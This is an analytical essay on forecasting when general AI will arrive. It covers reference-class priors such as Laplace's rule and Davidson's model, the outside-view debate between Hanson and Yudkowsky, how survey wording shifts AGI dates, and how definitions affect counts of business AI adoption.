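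The rule also works for something that has never happened. After n years without it, the chance of another year without it is (n + 1) / (n + 2). To get the chance of m more such years, we multiply m fractions of this kind, and nearly everything cancels. Subtracting the result from 1 gives

chance within the next m years = m / (n + m + 1)

If a forecaster defines the event as the arrival of a machine that can do nearly all human jobs, and the forecast period as the ten years from 2026, the only remaining choice is when to start counting.

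| Reference class | Counting from | Years without the event | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that do mental work | Pascal's calculator, 1642 | 384 | 2.5% |
| AI research | The Dartmouth workshop, 1956 | 70 | 12% |
| Large general-purpose language models | GPT-3, 2020 | 6 | 59% |

Three people could agree on every fact about the machines and still give these three answers. Someone who says that AI is just computing, and so starts counting from Pascal, gets about a fifth of the Dartmouth figure without looking at what any system can do.

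The last figure isn't credible, because the rule starts from an even chance of success in the first year. Someone using it in 2020 would have put the chance of such a machine by 2021 at 50%, and by 2026 at 86%. Six years of failure are too few to correct that starting point. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) gives the example of a building that has been standing for a month. Under Laplace's rule, we would expect it to last about another month, but we know most buildings last much longer.

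The 2.5% comes from the same rule, so being low doesn't make it trustworthy. In 1642 the rule would have given a 50% chance that within a year somebody would follow Pascal's adding machine with one that could do nearly everybody's job. That mistake is harder to see now because nearly four centuries of failure have lowered the estimate. The early answers also depend on the unit of time. For the first ten years of any count, the rule gives 91% if an attempt lasts a year, 83% if it lasts two years and 99% if it lasts a month.

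The exercise is about when such a machine might arrive, which could happen through many small steps. But a forecast of how suddenly change will come also depends on the choice of category. Jumps may be rare among technologies as a whole but common in a few kinds, and the forecaster still has to decide which kind LLMs are.

### Repairing the rule

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to keep the method but remove its absurd starting point. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and whose only news was an annual report on how many people were working on AI, how much computing power they used and whether anyone had built AGI. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human can, at no greater cost. He asked what probability this person should have given in 2021 to AGI being built by the end of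 2036.

Laplace's rule gives 20%. Davidson replaced the even chance with a lower first-trial probability, which is the chance of success on the first attempt. If it is 1 in N, the formula in its simplest version becomes

chance within the next m years = m / (N + n + m − 1)

With N = 2, this is Laplace's rule again. Davidson's central choice was N = 300. After 64 years without AGI, that makes the chance of AGI in the next 16 years 16 / 379, or 4.2%.

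He chose N by consulting reference classes, so the problem returns at this point. He used four:

- **Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is openly trying to build.** He listed 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years. Allowing for forgotten failures, he suggested 1 in 300 as a conservative figure and 1 in 50 as an optimistic one.
- **Technologies of this sort that fields were pursuing in 2020.** If every such project had good odds, the world would see more transformative inventions than it does, so the figure should be below 1 in 100.
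- **Inventions that transformed work and society.** On the assumption that there have been two, the figure should be below 1 in 130.
- **Famous mathematical conjectures.** In each year of research, mathematicians settle about 1 in 170 of those still open.

Davidson considered the first class the most informative and the last the least, although the last has the best data. He called all the arguments fairly weak and accepted values from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, which give a probability of about 1.5% to 9% by 2036.

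The repair greatly reduces the effect of the starting date. The next table applies his formula to the ten years from 2026.

| First-year chance | From 1642 | From 1956 | From 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 2.5% | 12% | 59% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.0% | 5.6% | 8.7% |
| 1 in 300 | 1.4% | 2.6% | 3.2% |

Davidson found the same pattern. Under Laplace's rule, moving the start date from 1800 to 2000 raised his estimate from 7% to 43%. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, moving the start date from 1956 to 2000 raised it only from 4.2% to 4.8%.

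However, each row holds the first-year chance fixed, which few people would do. Someone who counts from GPT-3 usually does so because she thinks a year of work on LLMs is far more likely to succeed than a year of work on gear wheels. If she gives the first year a chance of 1 in 20, the formula gives 29% for the next ten years. She can't use the formula to check whether 1 in 20 is reasonable, so she has to defend it with evidence about LLMs, such as how many tasks they can do and how fast they are improving.

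The arithmetic also gives little support to the view that the long wait shows AGI is far off. If the first-year chance was 1 in 1,000, then 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only to 1 in 1,064, so nearly all the pessimism was in the starting estimate. Davidson concludes that a probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5% has to come mainly from a prior belief that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. That belief may be right, but the history of computing since 1956 is little evidence for it.

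### Years, researchers and computing power

Counting in years gives 1957, when a handful of people worked on AI, the same weight as 2020, when many thousands did. Davidson therefore also counted an attempt each time the total amount of AI research ever done grew by 1%. He assumed growth of about 11% a year for AI, compared with 4.3% for research in general, so a year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many attempts as a year in a typical field. This raised his central estimate from 4% to 8%. The estimate rose to 15% when he counted each 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest system as an attempt, partly because he gave half the weight to a much later starting date.

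The same idea works against very early starting dates, because very little technology changed in a typical ancient year. One could count from 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have tried to save themselves work since farming began. If every year since then is one attempt, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to about 0.2%, almost regardless of the first-year chance. When Davidson instead weighted years by population, economic growth or technical progress, the seven millennia before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 modern years. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, his estimate was then about 3%, not far below the 4.2% he got by counting from 1956. Someone who traces AI back to Pascal or the abacus should make the same adjustment.

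Davidson's final estimate was a weighted mixture of models, with 10% of the initial weight on AGI being impossible. Each year without AGI shifts weight away from the models that gave it the highest chance of arriving early. For example, if a forecaster starts in 1956 with equal weights on first-year chances of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, the weights are about 7%, 36% and 56% by 2020. Mixing models is a sensible way to handle the reference class problem because the forecast doesn't depend on a single class, but Davidson set the initial weights by intuition.

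His central estimate was 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. He calculated that it would fall to 4.6% if 2025 passed without AGI, as it has. Some of his inputs are now out of date, though. He thought it conservative to assume that the most expensive training run by 2036 would use $100 million of computing, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that. An updated version would count many more failed attempts so far, and probably many more future ones.

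A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), which explains Davidson's model, calls the model useless because a "first trial" of AGI is not clearly defined. The objection has some force, since nobody can say what success in 1957 would have meant. Davidson argues that his results depend more on the inputs than on the picture of separate attempts. When the model assumes that AGI needs several breakthroughs, success in the first years becomes very unlikely, but the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 rises slightly if the chance over the first century stays the same.

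A more serious limit is that the model deliberately leaves out how close current systems are to AGI. In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson argued that if AGI could appear in a single leap at any time, an average wait of two centuries would mean a 1 in 200 chance next year. If it needs many small advances and researchers can see that they are only halfway, the chance next year is far smaller. Hanson believed the second, and put AI at least a century away. His reasoning is sound, but it also implies that the chance is far higher than 1 in 200 if researchers can see that they are nearly there.

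### The dispute over which class is right

Hanson and Yudkowsky have argued about reference classes for more than twenty years. They use Kahneman's distinction between the inside view, which starts from a project's details, and the outside view, which starts from how similar projects turned out.

Hanson usually puts AI in the category of past innovation. In the AI Impacts interview, he says that most innovation consists of many small improvements and a few larger ones. The performance of the best locomotives, for example, rose in fairly small steps. Likewise, the few most cited papers in every academic field receive only a modest share of its citations. He accepts that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at Go in 2016, was a larger step than usual, but he thinks it fits the previous seventy years of computing. Together with his work on the slow automation of jobs, this makes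 a reasonable case for expecting progress to remain gradual.

But when Hanson forecasts economic growth, he uses a different reference class and gets a very different answer. By his figures, which Yudkowsky quotes in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the number of human hunters every 230,000 years, and the number of farmers every 860 years. Since industry began, the economy's doubling time has fallen from 58 years to about 15. Each new mode of growth was far faster than the last and came with little warning. Hanson estimates that in the next mode the economy will double every week or two.

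Three transitions are a very small sample, and the result depends on the method. Dividing 15 years by each of the three past speed-ups gives results from about three weeks to three months, but any of these would be the most abrupt change in economic history. Hanson's two views are consistent, since growth may be steady within a mode and jump between modes. But if so, we can't tell from the record of computing whether the next jump is near, because that record lies entirely within the industrial mode.

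Yudkowsky rejected this approach in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a 2005 message to a mailing list, writing that "There *is* no outside view of when AI will arrive." He thinks the outside view requires past cases that are nearly interchangeable with the new one, as the curriculum teams were. If the class isn't obvious, a forecaster will tend to pick one that gives the answer he already has in mind. Hanson had proposed collecting predictions of events that the predictor called unprecedented and checking how many came true. Yudkowsky asked why he shouldn't instead collect predictions by people whose names end in N.

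In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) replied by quoting a warning from the paper under discussion that people normally treat important decisions as unique even when they have information about similar cases. He said that even a crude comparison with such cases tends to beat an expert's detailed intuition, as simple statistical formulas often do. That is true of many repeated problems, such as predicting which students will pass a course. But the evidence comes from problems where people could check hundreds of outcomes, so it doesn't show that crude comparisons also do better when people disagree about which class of cases to use.

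Yudkowsky's 2010 essay also distinguishes between predicting events that closely resemble past ones and predicting new kinds of event. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked when they usually finished, they said one day before. Yudkowsky compares predicting the next essay to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. He doesn't think predicting the effects of self-improving AI is like this. He calls arguments about which past events to compare it with "reference class tennis", because each side can easily win by using its own class. One commenter had dismissed such AI by grouping it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true. Hanson had compared it to farming and industry. Yudkowsky says that if he had to choose a class, he would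 pick the origin of life and the beginning of human design.

Yudkowsky would rather reason from causes and accept vague predictions. A reply under the essay, evidently by Hanson, asks about the track record of the abstractions this reasoning relies on, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving". The question is fair because, although Yudkowsky is right that three or four loosely similar events are not a statistical sample, a causal story about a machine nobody has built has no past cases to test it against.

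### Human evolution as a precedent

Others look for a precedent in biology. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six or seven million years ago, which is not long in evolutionary terms, and a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yet humans have built cities and gone to the Moon. If a fairly small change in the brain had such large effects, a fairly small improvement in an AI system might have large effects too.

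AI Impacts answers that evolution favoured animals that prospered physically and socially in the short term, not those that could do engineering. By that standard, it isn't clear that early humans were far ahead of other apes. Developers aim at useful work, so they should find the intermediate stages that evolution skipped, such as a system with the equivalent of a chimpanzee's brain that does human work somewhat badly. The argument from brain size is also weak because, if more hardware brought outsized gains, developers would have bought a great deal of it before they came near AGI, and adding more then couldn't produce a sudden gain.

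It is also uncertain whether humans succeeded through individual intelligence. Hanson argues that the decisive change was the ability to accumulate discoveries by copying one another. Copying requires watching someone closely, matching their movements to one's own, and having fine enough control to repeat them. He thinks our ancestors were only modestly better at these things than chimpanzees. On this account, several abilities improved a little and together passed a threshold, without any new design in the brain.

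Hanson offers this as a reason not to expect a single great breakthrough in AI. But people who worry about sudden AI have in mind modest improvements followed by an enormous change in effects. A better answer is that LLMs have already had much of this benefit, because they learn from text that records centuries of human discoveries. They can't cross the same threshold again, although they might gain from another one if they began to accumulate their own knowledge.

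AI Impacts considers the argument from human evolution weak but says that research could strengthen it, for example by showing that individual humans are far better than apes at skills that evolution was selecting for. Human evolution is also a single case, and not a random one, because any species that can discuss its own rise will find something similar in its past.

### Naming the comparison

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, thinks the term "outside view" has made these disputes worse. In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), he says people use it for reference classes, extrapolated trends, deference to experts, corrections for bias, hunches about what is likely, and distrust of anything that sounds like science fiction. He lists one well-known model of AI timelines as both an outside view and an inside view. His impression is that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class.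 The other uses benefit from the good reputation of reference classes, which comes from studies of things like homework.

Kokotajlo doesn't object to any of these methods. He wants people to name the one they are using, and he cites Davidson's four classes as a proper use. One reader replied that people misuse "truth" as well, so it would be enough to ask what a speaker means. Another still finds the two terms helpful for distinguishing arguments based on patterns from arguments based on mechanisms. Asking what a speaker means seems sufficient, but Kokotajlo's list is useful for examining the objection. Scholl and Hanson's study of 832 kinds of job is a reference class with data. Szabo's history, from mechanical calculators to typesetting, is closer to an analogy, which Kokotajlo describes as a reference class with lower standards.

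"AI is just computing" is also a choice of reference class, and it needs its own defence. In his AI Impacts interview, Hanson says that past experience is relevant as long as the problems, tools, people and incentives remain similar, but not if the regime changes. An objector can make a good case that some of these have remained similar. Hospitals still answer for their mistakes, so the years they took to adopt electronic records are a sensible guide to how soon they will let an LLM plan treatments. It is much harder to argue that payroll programs are a guide to LLM test scores, because an LLM can improve at many unrelated tasks at once.

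People who count only LLMs also have to defend their choice of category. It leaves them with a few years of data, and a short record can support almost any forecast, as the 59% shows. But pointing out that LLMs run on computers doesn't support the objection to sudden change. A machine that could do nearly all human jobs would also run on a computer, so classing it as computing doesn't make its arrival any less likely.

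## How definitions change forecasts and measurements

Forecasts published in 2026 of when AI will be able to match or outdo people range from 2028 to 2098. The forecasters disagree about the future, but they are also answering different questions. Forecasters who replace "AI" with a stated criterion can choose something machines can do, a share of human work machines could take over, or a change in society, and each choice gives a different date.

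### Every task and every occupation

The best evidence on wording comes from a survey of AI researchers that AI Impacts has repeated since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the 2023 edition, which had 2,778 participants. One question was when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", defined as unaided machines being able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another was when there would be "full automation of labor", defined as machines being able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. For both, participants were told to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

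The combined answers gave an even chance of machines that can do every task by 2047, and of machines that can do every occupation by 2116. These dates are hard to reconcile. If an occupation consists of tasks, then machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so for any year t

chance of all occupations by t ≥ chance of all tasks by t

The answers break this rule by 69 years. Perhaps no individual contradicted themselves, because the survey often gave different versions of a question to different random groups. But groups drawn at random from the same researchers should still give similar dates.

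Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap. Only the tasks question asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations question followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and a request to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just pictured a very hard case may take "every occupation" more literally than others take "every task". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the gap as a framing effect, which seems the most likely explanation.

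The gap has narrowed to 56 years. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts ran the latest edition of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The date for every task had moved to 2042 and the date for every occupation to 2098. About 10% of the invited researchers responded, and those at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because their employers publish less than they used to. The answers also predate the models of 2025 and 2026.

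Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In the 2023 survey, half of the respondents named the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the probability that it would happen by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For machines that can do every task, respondents who named years put the 50% chance 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers.

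Wording also affects what researchers seem to think about sudden change. Respondents to the survey read an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent thought there was about an even chance that this argument was broadly correct. But when respondents estimated how likely global technological progress was to speed up dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence, the median was only 20%. The shorter period accounts for some of the difference. People probably also find it easier to agree that an argument sounds right than to put a high probability on the event it describes.

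### Half of all work or nearly all of it

A forecaster can define advanced AI by the share of human work it can do, instead of requiring it to do all of it. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) define transformative AI as AI that significantly transforms society by replacing people in at least half of economically useful work. They surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and got 164 complete responses. They asked when AI systems would be able to do a given percentage of the tasks that people are currently paid to do, at least as well as a typical person. The questionnaire did not mention transformative AI or AGI.

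| Share of paid tasks that AI systems could do | Median time to an even chance | Year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 years | 2028 |
| 90% | 25 years | 2043 |
| 99% | 50 years | 2068 |

On these figures, going from 90% to 99% takes as long as reaching 90%. People who expect transformative AI in the 2020s and people who expect it in the 2060s may therefore agree about how the technology will progress and differ only about how much human work it must be able to do to count as transformative.

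The forecasts also depend on whether one system must do all the work. The dates in the table allow a collection of separate systems, each doing its own part. For a single broadly capable system, the median forecast for 90% of tasks was 32.5 years instead of 25. For 99% of tasks, it was 50 years in both cases.

The questions don't quite match the definition, though. The definition is about replacing people in a share of the work, whereas the questions were about what would be feasible for a share of the different tasks, whether or not machines had replaced anyone. Suppose there are 100 kinds of paid task, and the 50 easiest to automate take up 20% of all working hours. Machines that can do those 50 can do half of the tasks but only a fifth of the work. If the easiest 50 take up 80% of the hours, the same survey answer describes a far bigger change.

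The choice of average matters as much as the choice of threshold. For 90% of tasks, the median respondent gave a 50% chance within 25 years, but the mean of the same answers was 65 years because a few people gave very distant dates. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the AI Impacts dates also depend on analysts' judgement about how to fit a curve to each person's few answers and how to combine the curves, which a headline such as "experts expect AGI by" some year leaves out.

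### Defining AI by its effects

Holden Karnofsky defines transformative AI by comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. This definition doesn't depend on a list of tasks, and it largely avoids the question of what counts as AI. If output starts growing ten times faster because of new machines, economists can measure the growth without first deciding whether a route planner is AI.

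But such a comparison is vague about how large the effect has to be. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, try to make it more precise by distinguishing three levels:

- **Narrowly transformative:** a practically irreversible change in one domain, as nuclear weapons brought to warfare.
- **Transformative:** a practically irreversible change in most important aspects of life, as electricity brought.
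- **Radically transformative:** a change of that breadth which also radically shifts measures of human progress, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

They call a change "practically irreversible" if no motivated group could undo it with the knowledge and resources it has. Electricity qualifies because getting rid of it now would disrupt hospitals and trade so badly that many people would die.

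These levels help people notice when they are making different claims, for example that AI will transform policing or that it will transform civilisation. They also separate impact from capability, since Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that wider use of existing surveillance technology could permanently change policing without any technical advance.

A definition by effect doesn't identify which system to watch. Nobody who saw an early steam engine pumping water out of a mine could have known from the engine that it belonged to an industrial revolution. Because of this problem, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define each level by a technology's *potential* to have the effect. However, almost any new technology has some potential, and deciding how much requires a theory of which capabilities lead to which effects. They leave that theory to future research. They also note that no single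 technology clearly caused a change as large as the Industrial Revolution. That change seems to have come from a cluster of technologies, so there may be no single system to look for.

A forecast about effects can therefore be useful for planning but not as a warning. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the median expert on a Forecasting Research Institute panel expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. A government could reasonably prepare for that, but it couldn't use the forecast to decide which of next year's models to test.

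### From 2028 to 2098

The same panel expects AGI later than this large effect, because the survey's definition of AGI is demanding. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the 2026 survey, counts a system as AGI only if it is better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that they do, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who are people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests.

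The experts see an even chance of AGI some years after 2050, not by 2050. If there is an 80% chance that it arrives before 2100, and half of that chance falls before 2050, the chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. This is only approximate, since medians from a group don't combine exactly as one person's probabilities do.

The forecasting website Metaculus has two questions about AGI with much earlier dates. On 26 July 2026 it listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", each with between 1,800 and 2,000 forecasters. Both questions require one system to pass a set of tests. The tests for "weakly general AI" include a school mathematics exam and an old video game, while the "first general AI system" must also assemble a model car from instructions.

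| What has to happen | Whose forecast | Median or even-chance date |
|---|---|---|
| One system passes Metaculus's easier set of tests | Metaculus users, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| One system passes the harder set | Metaculus users, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2042 |
| A system beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Expert panel, April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
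| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2098 |

Some of this spread comes from differences between the groups and in when they answered. Metaculus users may be more optimistic than academics, for example. But the two Metaculus dates are four years apart even though they come from similar crowds on the same day, and the two dates from AI researchers are 56 years apart even though they come from a single survey.

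A more demanding definition doesn't reliably produce a later date either. The date for AI doing every task, including physical ones, is eight years earlier than the date for AI beating most professionals at desk work, even though doing every task sounds harder. Anyone who quotes a date from this table as evidence that AI will or won't arrive soon should also quote the question.

The rule for settling a question also affects what a forecast means. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), an earlier report from the same panel, seemed to give a 23% chance of a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. But the panelists had estimated what share of the panel would later say that this scenario best matched reality. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording after criticism, as recorded in a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

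Two panelists can both answer 23% for the rapid scenario while expecting different results. One is certain that exactly 23 of 100 colleagues will choose it, so she sees no chance that most of them will. The other thinks there is a 23% chance that all 100 will choose it and a 77% chance that none will, so he sees a substantial chance that the panel will agree progress was rapid.

### Whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

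A forecast with no criterion may be impossible to settle. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to its first customers in early September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that it might mark the start of the AGI era, according to a *Bloomberg* report on Insider.gr. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that Astra was AGI, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión. ARC Prize didn't call it AGI either, although the model scored nearly perfectly on one version of ARC Prize's puzzle test.

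Suppose two friends made a bet in 2021 on whether AGI would exist by the end of 2026, without writing down a definition. They can now agree on all of Astra's test results and still not know who has won. Under AI Impacts' criterion, which covers every human task, the friend who bet against AGI would be well ahead, since the survey's examples include installing the wiring in a house. The Forecasting Research Institute's criterion would also favour that friend, because nobody has shown that Astra beats top professionals in every desk job. If they had agreed to let the developer decide, the other friend might already have a case.

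Even when researchers are given the same definition of AGI, they can disagree about whether it already exists. In early October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had written or contributed to papers on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. Of those polled, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% within three to five. About half thought it needs a fundamental breakthrough.

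The poll is small, and some of these researchers may know more about current models than others. But if people who share a definition can't agree whether something already exists, the definition probably lacks a test. This one doesn't specify how many tasks make "a wide range", who counts as well trained, or who compares the system's work with a person's. An LLM that drafts good contracts and bad architectural plans could pass or fail, depending on how a reader settles those points.

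### Counting the firms that use AI

Measurements of the present depend on definitions as much as forecasts do. Since September 2023 the US Census Bureau has asked a large sample of businesses about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Until October 2025, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, the bureau asked whether the business had used AI in producing goods or services in the previous two weeks. By autumn 2025 about 10% of firms answered yes.

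The old question was harder to answer than it looks. A bakery that used an LLM to write its advertisements and sort job applications could truthfully say no, because it didn't use the LLM to make bread. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* adds that a software company might not know what its "goods and services" are. These criticisms of the question are reasonable. Ramp, which sells payment cards and spending software to businesses, also used its data on what they buy to estimate that 46.6% used AI, but that figure shouldn't be taken as a national rate because its customers are not a random sample of American firms.

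In its 2025 request to change the *Business Trends and Outlook Survey*, the U.S. Census Bureau said the revision was meant to capture how businesses use AI, including generative AI, across a broad range of functions. Grundy and Breaux (2026) report in the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* that the agency revised the core questions on 17 November 2025 and began a supplement covering 15 business functions, including finance, marketing and customer service. Once use in any business function counted, the reported share of businesses using AI rose to 18%.

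We can infer almost nothing from this 8-point rise about what firms did that month. Poleg charts the two versions as separate series and attributes the jump to the change of definition, not to adoption. If the series were joined into one line, the jump would look like a sudden change. The share had previously grown by about 3 percentage points a year on average, so the rise equals about 2.7 years of growth (8 / 3).

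The size of this false jump, measured in years of growth, depends on how one draws the earlier trend. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg fits two straight lines to the answers to the old question and finds that growth rose from 1.2 points a year to 4.4 around August 2024. He calls the result exploratory because he used a computer search to choose where the trend bends. The jump from the change of wording equals about 1.8 years of growth at the faster rate, or 6.7 years at the slower one.

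The old question could also have missed a sudden change. If thousands of firms had handed their bookkeeping to LLMs in the summer of 2025, many could have kept answering no. The smooth line from the old question is therefore weaker evidence of gradual change than it appears.

The question's wording has not changed since November 2025, so the newer figures can be compared with one another. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, puts AI use at 18% for November 2025 to January 2026, with firms expecting 22% within six months. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* gives 19.8% on 3 May 2026, with 39.7% in the information sector and around 14% in retail. Figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August indicate a rise from 18% to 22% in eight months. That is about 6 points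 a year, faster than Poleg's 4.4, but part of the difference may come from the broader question. If a question counts nearly twice as many users, the same spread of the technology will also add nearly twice as many points a year.

A different unit of counting changes the result again. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that weighting firms by number of employees raises the 18% to 32%, because large firms are more likely to use AI. If nine firms have 10 employees each, a tenth firm has 90, and only the largest uses AI, then 10% of the firms use it, but they employ 50% of the workers. The 50% can overstate how many workers use AI, since all 90 employees count even if only the marketing team has tried it. Surveys of workers can also show higher figures than surveys of firms, because some people use a chatbot without telling their employer.

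The St. Louis Fed attributes most of the disagreement between surveys of firms to how they measure AI use. That seems right, and none of these figures is the true rate of AI use. For someone interested in jobs, the number of hours of work LLMs do, or save, in a typical week would be a better measure.

### Old software under a new label

Answers to such surveys also depend on what suppliers call their products. In 2019 the London investment firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European startups classed as AI companies and found no evidence in about 40% of them that AI played an important part in what they sold. Other companies that track startups had often applied the label, but few of the startups had a reason to object. MMC also found that startups with AI attracted 15% to 50% more money in funding rounds than other software companies.

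In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced that two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, had agreed to pay a total of $400,000 in penalties over false claims about their use of AI. The SEC said Delphia had claimed to use machine learning on its clients' data to choose investments when it didn't.

These cases concern what firms tell investors and customers, so they don't show how many firms mislabel their software in surveys. However, even a little relabelling could distort a survey. Suppose that 180 of 1,000 firms say they use AI. Over the next few months no firm changes its software, but suppliers rename their products, and one in twenty of the other 820 firms starts to say yes. That adds 41 firms and brings the share to 22.1%, about the same rise as the Census Bureau measured in 2026. There is no evidence that relabelling caused that rise, and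 the spread of chatbots is a more plausible explanation, but a yes-or-no question can't distinguish between the two.

The AI effect could instead lower the figures, because firms that no longer think of a spam filter or an automatic translation as AI will leave it out. A survey could reduce both problems by asking about specific products and uses, such as whether staff used a chatbot to draft letters. The Census supplement partly does this by listing the business functions for which firms use AI, but firms must still decide what counts as AI.

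### What a usable claim has to state

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) make the testable forecast that, if recent trends continue, leading LLMs will complete most text-based work tasks with a success rate of 88% to 97% by 2030. They base this on more than 6,000 tasks drawn from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations, and on over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

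In this forecast, success means work of minimally sufficient quality. Employers who need better work will have to wait longer, and the forecast doesn't apply to tasks that aren't mainly text. Readers can see these limits because the claim is precise.

Mertens and colleagues also looked for "crashing waves", in which a model's abilities jump abruptly on a narrow set of tasks, and found little evidence of them. Most progress looked like a "rising tide", with performance improving continuously across many tasks. This supports the expectation of gradual change in capability, at least for text-based work over those months. The evidence comes from data on LLMs, so it bears on the objection more directly than the vagueness of "AI" does, and it doesn't depend on LLMs being the same sort of thing as spreadsheets.

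The easiest claims to check may not be the ones people care about. A system could pass all of Metaculus's tests and change very little, or fail to assemble the model car and still do most office work. It helps to make several narrow forecasts and see whether they support the same conclusion. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. People who disagree about what AGI is can still check these answers against METR's published tests.

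A usable claim about AI needs a specific system or capability, a measure, a threshold and a date. A claim about sudden change also needs a period within which the change would happen. "Sudden disruption from AI is unlikely" has none of these. Someone who holds this view could instead predict that, before 2036, the share of written customer enquiries that LLMs answer without human review at the ten largest American banks will not rise from below 10% to above 50% within any twelve months. Testing this would require the banks to publish their figures, and the forecaster might want similar predictions for hospitals and law firms. But someone who disagreed could bet against the prediction, and the two could settle the bet without agreeing on what counts as AI.
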